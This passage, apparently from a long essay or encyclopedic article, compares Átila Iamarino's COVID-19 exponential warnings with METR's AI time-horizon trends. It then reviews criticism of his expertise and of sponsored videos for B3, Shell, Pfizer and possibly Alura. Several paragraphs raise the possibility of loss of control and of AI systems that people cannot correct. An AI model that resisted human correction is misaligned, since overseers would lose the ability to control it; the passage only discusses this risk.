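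With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the epidemic formula gives growth of almost sevenfold a year. A thousandfold increase, which takes a month in the virus example, would take more than three and a half years. That is very fast for a technology, but it leaves time for a parliament to pass a law.

The spread of the virus and the progress of AI differ more in their causes than in their speed. A virus spreads by itself, and people have to act to stop it. In May 2020 Iamarino said that each infected Brazilian was infecting two or three others, which is a reason to expect exponential growth before it shows in the data. METR's exponential only describes past data, which it fitted better than the other curves its researchers tried. AI progress depends on companies buying more chips and finding better training methods, and it would slow if they stopped paying for them.

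This contrast is becoming less sharp because AI now helps to build AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. A better model does more research, which produces a better model, much as each infection produces more infections. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it more likely than before that this loop will accelerate, but far from inevitable, because the supply of computing power for experiments could become the limit.

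An epidemic also has a ceiling known in advance, the number of people who can catch the virus, but nobody knows the ceiling for AI or whether there is one within reach. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Its tests reached their limits before any slowdown appeared, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

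Deaths are also much easier to interpret than time horizons. Brazil missed many COVID-19 cases, and Iamarino thought the real number was at least five times the official one, but each death counts the same and is itself the harm. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean twice the capability or harm of a five-hour one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps. The growth rate of horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves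 by a factor of 2.3.

Real work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the tasks researchers give an AI may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, but METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These findings don't disprove the growth, but they mean that a communicator can't infer its consequences from the curve, as Iamarino could with deaths. For instance, time horizons don't measure what a system aims at or whether people can correct it, and loss of control depends on both.

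Iamarino told *Roda Viva* that the consequences of COVID-19 arrive in two weeks or a month, so anyone denying the truth would soon have to change their story. Forecasts of AI capability can also fail quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, after the new model Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) had judged this guess much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A warning about loss of control has no date by which it can be tested, so a year without incident doesn't refute it. If it came true, there might be no chance to apply what was learned.

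The conditional form of his warning suits AI, provided that the condition is always stated with the forecast. For example, if the doubling time remains 130.8 days, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 becomes 83 hours by February 2027, or about two working weeks. An honest forecaster would add that the 12 hours could have been anything from 5.3 to 66, so the projection runs from 37 hours to more than 450. Iamarino gave no such range in the livestream, and doing so would have spared him some of the trouble he had that August.

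Of everything in his COVID-19 warnings, his advice is the hardest to adapt to AI. The livestream carried the hashtag #FiqueEmCasa ("stay at home"), and a viewer who obeyed it cut off a possible chain of infection that same day, but a viewer who gives up ChatGPT has no noticeable effect on how fast companies develop AI. She can check what a chatbot tells her, learn which parts of her job it does well, and press her representatives over the AI bill. Only pressing her representatives could affect the pace of development, and that takes years because it has to go through Congress.

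## Criticisms of his expertise, sponsors and framing, and the replies

Apart from the dispute over his forecast of a million deaths, most published criticism of Iamarino concerns a 2020 video about the free market and his 2024 advertisements for Shell. Neither was about AI, but they raise questions that also apply to his AI work: whether a biologist should explain other people's fields, and who pays him to do it.

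### The free market and the anthill

On 15 October 2020 Nerdologia published a video called "O livre mercado é um computador" ("The free market is a computer"). Iamarino opened by promising to connect the market, the stock exchange, a computer and an anthill. He then announced the sponsors, both of which earn money when people trade: B3, which runs Brazil's stock exchange, and Nova Futura Investimentos, a brokerage.

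Blanco, Amaral and Goulart (2022), in *Disputas interseccionais a partir da divulgação científica nas plataformas digitais*, studied the video and the reaction to it on Twitter. In their summary, Iamarino explained that prices move with supply, demand, infrastructure and much else, and that an anthill runs on the smells given off by ants with different jobs. He called both processes computation. The idea is old in economics. If a drought ruins the wheat harvest, flour becomes more expensive, and a baker who has never heard of the drought uses less of it. The change in price determines how the flour is shared without anyone having to work it out.

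Much of the criticism concerned a 15-second passage. Iamarino said that when people began discussing socialism and capitalism at the start of the twentieth century, defenders of markets argued that buying and selling set the value of a loaf of bread far more efficiently than a central decision-maker. Blanco and colleagues object that the video makes financial markets look rational, like a computer, and natural, like an anthill, and makes socialism look authoritarian. They also fault him for not asking whether markets and ant colonies are comparable, a question he was well placed to ask as a biologist. Worker ants in a colony are usually close relatives that share an interest in its survival, whereas a buyer and a seller want different prices.

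An economist would probably have caught two other problems. People had been arguing about socialism and capitalism since the nineteenth century, and the dispute that began around 1920 was a narrower one about whether a planned economy could calculate sensible prices. The passage also gives only one side of that dispute. In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange, a socialist, described the market as a pre-electronic computing device and argued that an electronic computer could solve the same equations in less than a second, so the comparison in Iamarino's title could support either side.

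Blanco and colleagues collected by hand the replies to Nerdologia's tweet about the video, searched Twitter for other mentions up to 20 October, and sorted the messages into four subjects. People asked whether Iamarino, a biologist, had the authority to discuss economics, argued about whether he was attacking socialism, compared the video with the fake news he campaigned against, and criticised him for taking the sponsors' money. The great majority of the messages were negative, but the researchers give no count. People who liked the video also had less reason to tweet about it, so the sample isn't a reliable guide to what a typical viewer thought.

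Blanco and colleagues themselves argue that Iamarino has two conflicting jobs. An influencer earns part of his living from advertorials, paid content in the style of his ordinary work. A science communicator is useful only if people believe that he follows the evidence. They argue that in this video he used the credibility he had earned in microbiology to speak about a subject outside his training, for companies with a stake in it. They borrow the philosopher Donna Haraway's idea of the "modest witness", a scientist whose own position goes unnoticed, so that people accept his statements as science and treat criticism of him as an attack on science. The tweets fit this description, since many critics were careful to add that they still trusted him on biology and viruses. Blanco and colleagues interpret this as an effort not to be mistaken for science deniers.

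Blanco and colleagues also argue that Iamarino kept his authority because a white, middle-class, heterosexual man can pass as neutral. Some users asked the social-science communicators Jones Manoel, who is Black, and Sabrina Fernandes to answer the video. Blanco and colleagues think critics can more easily dismiss communicators like these two as activists. This is plausible, but they did not compare the reaction to Iamarino with the reaction to a similar mistake by Manoel or Fernandes. Iamarino's pandemic work could also be enough to explain why his critics were polite.

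Iamarino replied to one critic, a political scientist who asked him on Twitter how the video fitted with his support for universal public health care. He distinguished the free market from austerity policies. Blanco and colleagues regard this as a retreat into neutrality, but he was right to separate the two. Someone can want markets to set the price of bread and the state to pay for hospitals, and most rich countries do both. His reply doesn't address the complaint about the sponsors.

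At the end of the video, Iamarino had also answered a viewer who criticized an earlier episode, on whether a love potion could exist, as biologically determinist. He broadly agreed, but said the determinism was the fun of the episode. Blanco and colleagues infer that the producers knew the limits of explaining social life through biology and chose to entertain.

### A biologist explaining AI

AI is not Iamarino's field either, and he had been out of research for years when he made his ChatGPT video. Blanco and colleagues write that he left in 2015 to work on Nerdologia full time. Their objection about economics therefore also applies to AI, since viewers who learned to trust him on viruses cannot tell which of his statements about language models he is qualified to check. The video's description credits a director, an editor, an animator and a content assistant, but no AI researcher, though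 he may have consulted one without saying so.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Researchers have thoroughly documented how a language model predicts the next word, and a scientist who reads their papers carefully can explain it correctly. His year in biostatistics probably helps, because a language model is a statistical model. That training helps much less with judging whether the next system will be far more capable, or how likely loss of control is. Specialists disagree about both, and an outsider has trouble telling a fringe opinion from a common one.

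AI's effects on Google's revenue and people's jobs are questions of economics, which is as far from Iamarino's training as the subject of the anthill video was. Most AI researchers aren't trained in economics either, so requiring that only they explain AI would not solve the problem. A list of sources helps more, because viewers can use it to check a claim without trusting the person who makes it. The ChatGPT video has one, though presumably few viewers used it.

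### The Shell videos

In September and October 2024 Iamarino took part in an advertising campaign for the oil company Shell, marked on his social networks as a "paid partnership". Pesquisa FAPESP's *Online science communicators discuss limits for advertising campaigns*, the English version of Schmidt's article, describes three videos, about Shell's ethanol, the difficulty of replacing fossil fuels, and the company's skill in making oil products. In the third, posted on 16 October, he said that Shell had the technology to extract oil safely, "providing essential energy and helping to power lives." That video had more than 3,000 comments by the next day, many of them hostile. The posts stayed online, but he closed the comments.

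ClimaInfo (2024), a Brazilian climate news service, published one of the harshest attacks within the week, when Brazil was about to host the 2025 UN climate conference, COP30. It accused the campaign of twisting the idea of an energy transition into a reason to keep producing oil, and suggested that discrediting science communication might be the industry's new way of misinforming the public. It cited the journalist Thais Lazzeri, who saw the campaign as part of a long effort by oil companies to keep their "social licence". The actress Laila Zaid said that oil companies had hired celebrities for years, but that a well-informed scientist could not claim ignorance of what oil does to the climate.

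Simone Evangelista, a communication researcher at Rio de Janeiro's state university, made a more careful version of the argument in *Entre a divulgação científica e o mercado* (2024). She pointed out that Iamarino had previously warned his followers about fossil fuels, and had even told them that scientists were once co-opted into writing papers that played down the link with climate change. In her view, oil companies now gain less from denying the problem than from appearing to know about it and to be doing all they can. A communicator with a solid record of climate warnings is more useful for that than a denier. This is greenwashing, the use of small environmental efforts to improve a polluting business's image, and it can work without false statements.

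Some commenters wrongly accused him of climate denial. Pesquisa FAPESP notes that the videos neither dispute nor minimise the role of fossil fuels in the climate crisis. *Consumo e tecnossolucionismo verde* (Garcia and Evangelista, 2026) is much more critical, but also accepts that he does not directly deny it. The paper counts five Shell-sponsored videos on his Instagram and analyses one dated 11 October 2024, in which he told viewers that Brazil could become carbon neutral before other countries because its energy was already relatively clean. He took this from scenarios published by Shell and gave no details of the calculation. According to the paper, he called oil essential to modern life and never directly mentioned the harm it does. This omission is harder to excuse because he had already explained that harm to the same audience.

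Iamarino did disclose the payment, with the hashtag #Publicidade ("advertising") on the 11 October video. Garcia and Evangelista found only the campaign's hashtags, and no such label, on a Shell video by Pedro Loos, a physics communicator with an even larger Instagram following.

A year later, DeSmog's *Soap Opera-inspired Clean Energy Ads Helped Shell Boost Petrol Sales in Brazil* (2025) added evidence about the campaign's purpose. Reporters had obtained documents on the work of VML, the advertising agency behind it. VML planned to use people's good opinion of clean energy to build trust in Shell and so sell more fuel, including petrol, at its stations. According to the documents, this approach raised fuel sales by 13%.

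That figure is weak evidence of Iamarino's own effect. The documents don't give the period or the volume of fuel, an agency has an incentive to credit its own campaign, and the campaign began in 2023 with two soap-opera stars, before he made these videos. DeSmog reports no evidence that he knew of the plan. But the documents undercut the idea that he was paid only to teach people about energy. Shell, VML and its parent company did not respond to DeSmog's requests for comment.

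### Replies from the communicators

Iamarino did not answer Pesquisa FAPESP's requests for an interview, and there is no known public defence by him of the Shell videos. Other communicators who worked with oil companies have defended themselves. Evangelista names five besides Iamarino, including Loos and the two women behind Nunca Vi 1 Cientista, Ana Bonassa and Laura Marise. In 2024, Bonassa and Marise agreed to host a podcast for the state oil company Petrobras. Bonassa told Pesquisa FAPESP that they accepted because having two women lead such a project would be good for representation in a field where men usually lead.

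Petrobras hired a group of science and climate influencers in 2025. One of them, known as Biologando, gave a different defence in Agência Pública's *How Brazil's oil giant is using GenZ science and climate influencers* (2025), saying that her team chooses its partners carefully and that her posts described real research at the company. Petrobras said the accusation of greenwashing was unfounded because the campaign used factual information.

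Much of what Iamarino told his followers about ethanol and carbon neutrality could also be called accurate, but accurate statements can still give viewers a greatly exaggerated idea of how far a company has moved away from oil. Clips by other influencers in the campaign showed off electric chargers. Shell's fuel-station company told DeSmog that 80 of its 6,500 stations in Brazil, or about 1.2%, had them.

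The more persuasive defence of sponsorship is that communicators need the money. Marise said it was romantic to think anyone could live on YouTube's payments and followers' donations, since a change in the algorithm can cut a month's income. She and Bonassa left research in 2022 to work on their channel, and they appeared in 40 advertising campaigns in 2024. How much Iamarino depends on advertising is unknown. Unlike most communicators, he has also received money from the Instituto Serrapilheira.

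### Where to draw the line

In 2021 CONAR, the Brazilian advertising industry's self-regulation council, published a guide instructing influencers to label all paid content. Carolina Terra, a public relations specialist at the University of São Paulo, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the guide does not cover conflicts of interest, which influencers must judge for themselves. Iamarino therefore met the guide's main requirement by labeling the Shell videos, but this did not answer his critics, who already knew that Shell had paid.

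Newspapers dealt with a similar problem about a century ago by separating their reporters from their advertising departments. Eugênio Bucci, who studies journalism ethics, said they did so to protect their credibility, and that it increased their readership. A communicator who works largely alone can't make this separation, because the same person explains the science and presents the advertisement. The biologist Luiz Bento added that the public takes a science communicator's word as an endorsement by science.

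Some science communicators set their own limits on sponsorship. In 2023, the biologist César Favacho asked colleagues about an offer from a mining company and turned it down. The palaeontologist Beatriz Hörmanseder refused to advertise a shop that sold imported fossils, but made videos for an American processor manufacturer in exchange for a computer worth R$15,000 to R$20,000. The videos showed how she used the computer in her own work, to scan fossils in three dimensions.

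The journalist Sabine Righetti, of Unicamp, proposed that communicators decide in advance which money they will refuse, either because it conflicts with the evidence or because the subject is outside their expertise. She thinks private money is better spent on communicators with clear criteria than on less serious influencers. The expertise criterion would have ruled out the stock-exchange video. Applied strictly, it would also stop Iamarino from accepting money to make videos about AI. It would not rule out his advertising for the drug company Pfizer, which Evangelista dates to 2023, because vaccines are close to his field. But he had been a leading advocate of vaccination against COVID-19, and Pfizer sold one of the vaccines. The advertising came after his best-known pandemic work, so it is not evidence that the company influenced what he said in 2020.

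### Alura and AI sponsors

The description of Iamarino's ChatGPT video links to the technology school Alura through an address ending in "influencer-atila". A personalised address usually lets a company count the customers a particular person sends it, so Iamarino and Alura probably had a commercial arrangement. It could have been a sponsorship of this video, a longer contract covering many videos, or a commission on sales.

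The ChatGPT video's description doesn't mention a sponsor, but a copy of that text wouldn't show whether he announced one aloud, as he had with B3 and Nova Futura, or whether YouTube displayed a paid-promotion notice over the video. It is therefore unknown whether Alura paid for the video and, if it did, whether he told viewers.

Alura has an interest in the subject. Cordeiro reports in *Depois da Apple, aluno se destaca em concurso apoiado pelo Google* that it ran a week-long AI course with Google in May 2024, and that participants submitted more than 1,800 projects. It also uses influencers regularly. According to ABES, the Brazilian software industry's association, the game streamer Gaules was the face of all its campaigns until the end of 2024. Both examples come from more than a year after Iamarino's video. A school like Alura can gain from viewers who are excited about AI and from viewers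 who fear for their jobs, so it is unclear from the link which way a bias would run. The video's references include nothing about training courses.

No company that develops AI is known to have sponsored Iamarino. He identified the sponsors of the stock-exchange and Shell videos, so he would probably have identified an AI company too, but confirming that there was none would require checking the labels on all his posts since 2023. If such a sponsorship did appear, a useful test, based on the Shell videos, would be whether he stopped mentioning risks he had previously explained.

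### Framing

No named technologist, researcher or commentator is known to have said that Iamarino exaggerates, understates or misexplains AI, so there is no reply from him to report. Miguel Nicolelis, speaking to Terra, and Tatiana Roque expressed scepticism about AI and the companies that sell it, not about Iamarino's account of it.
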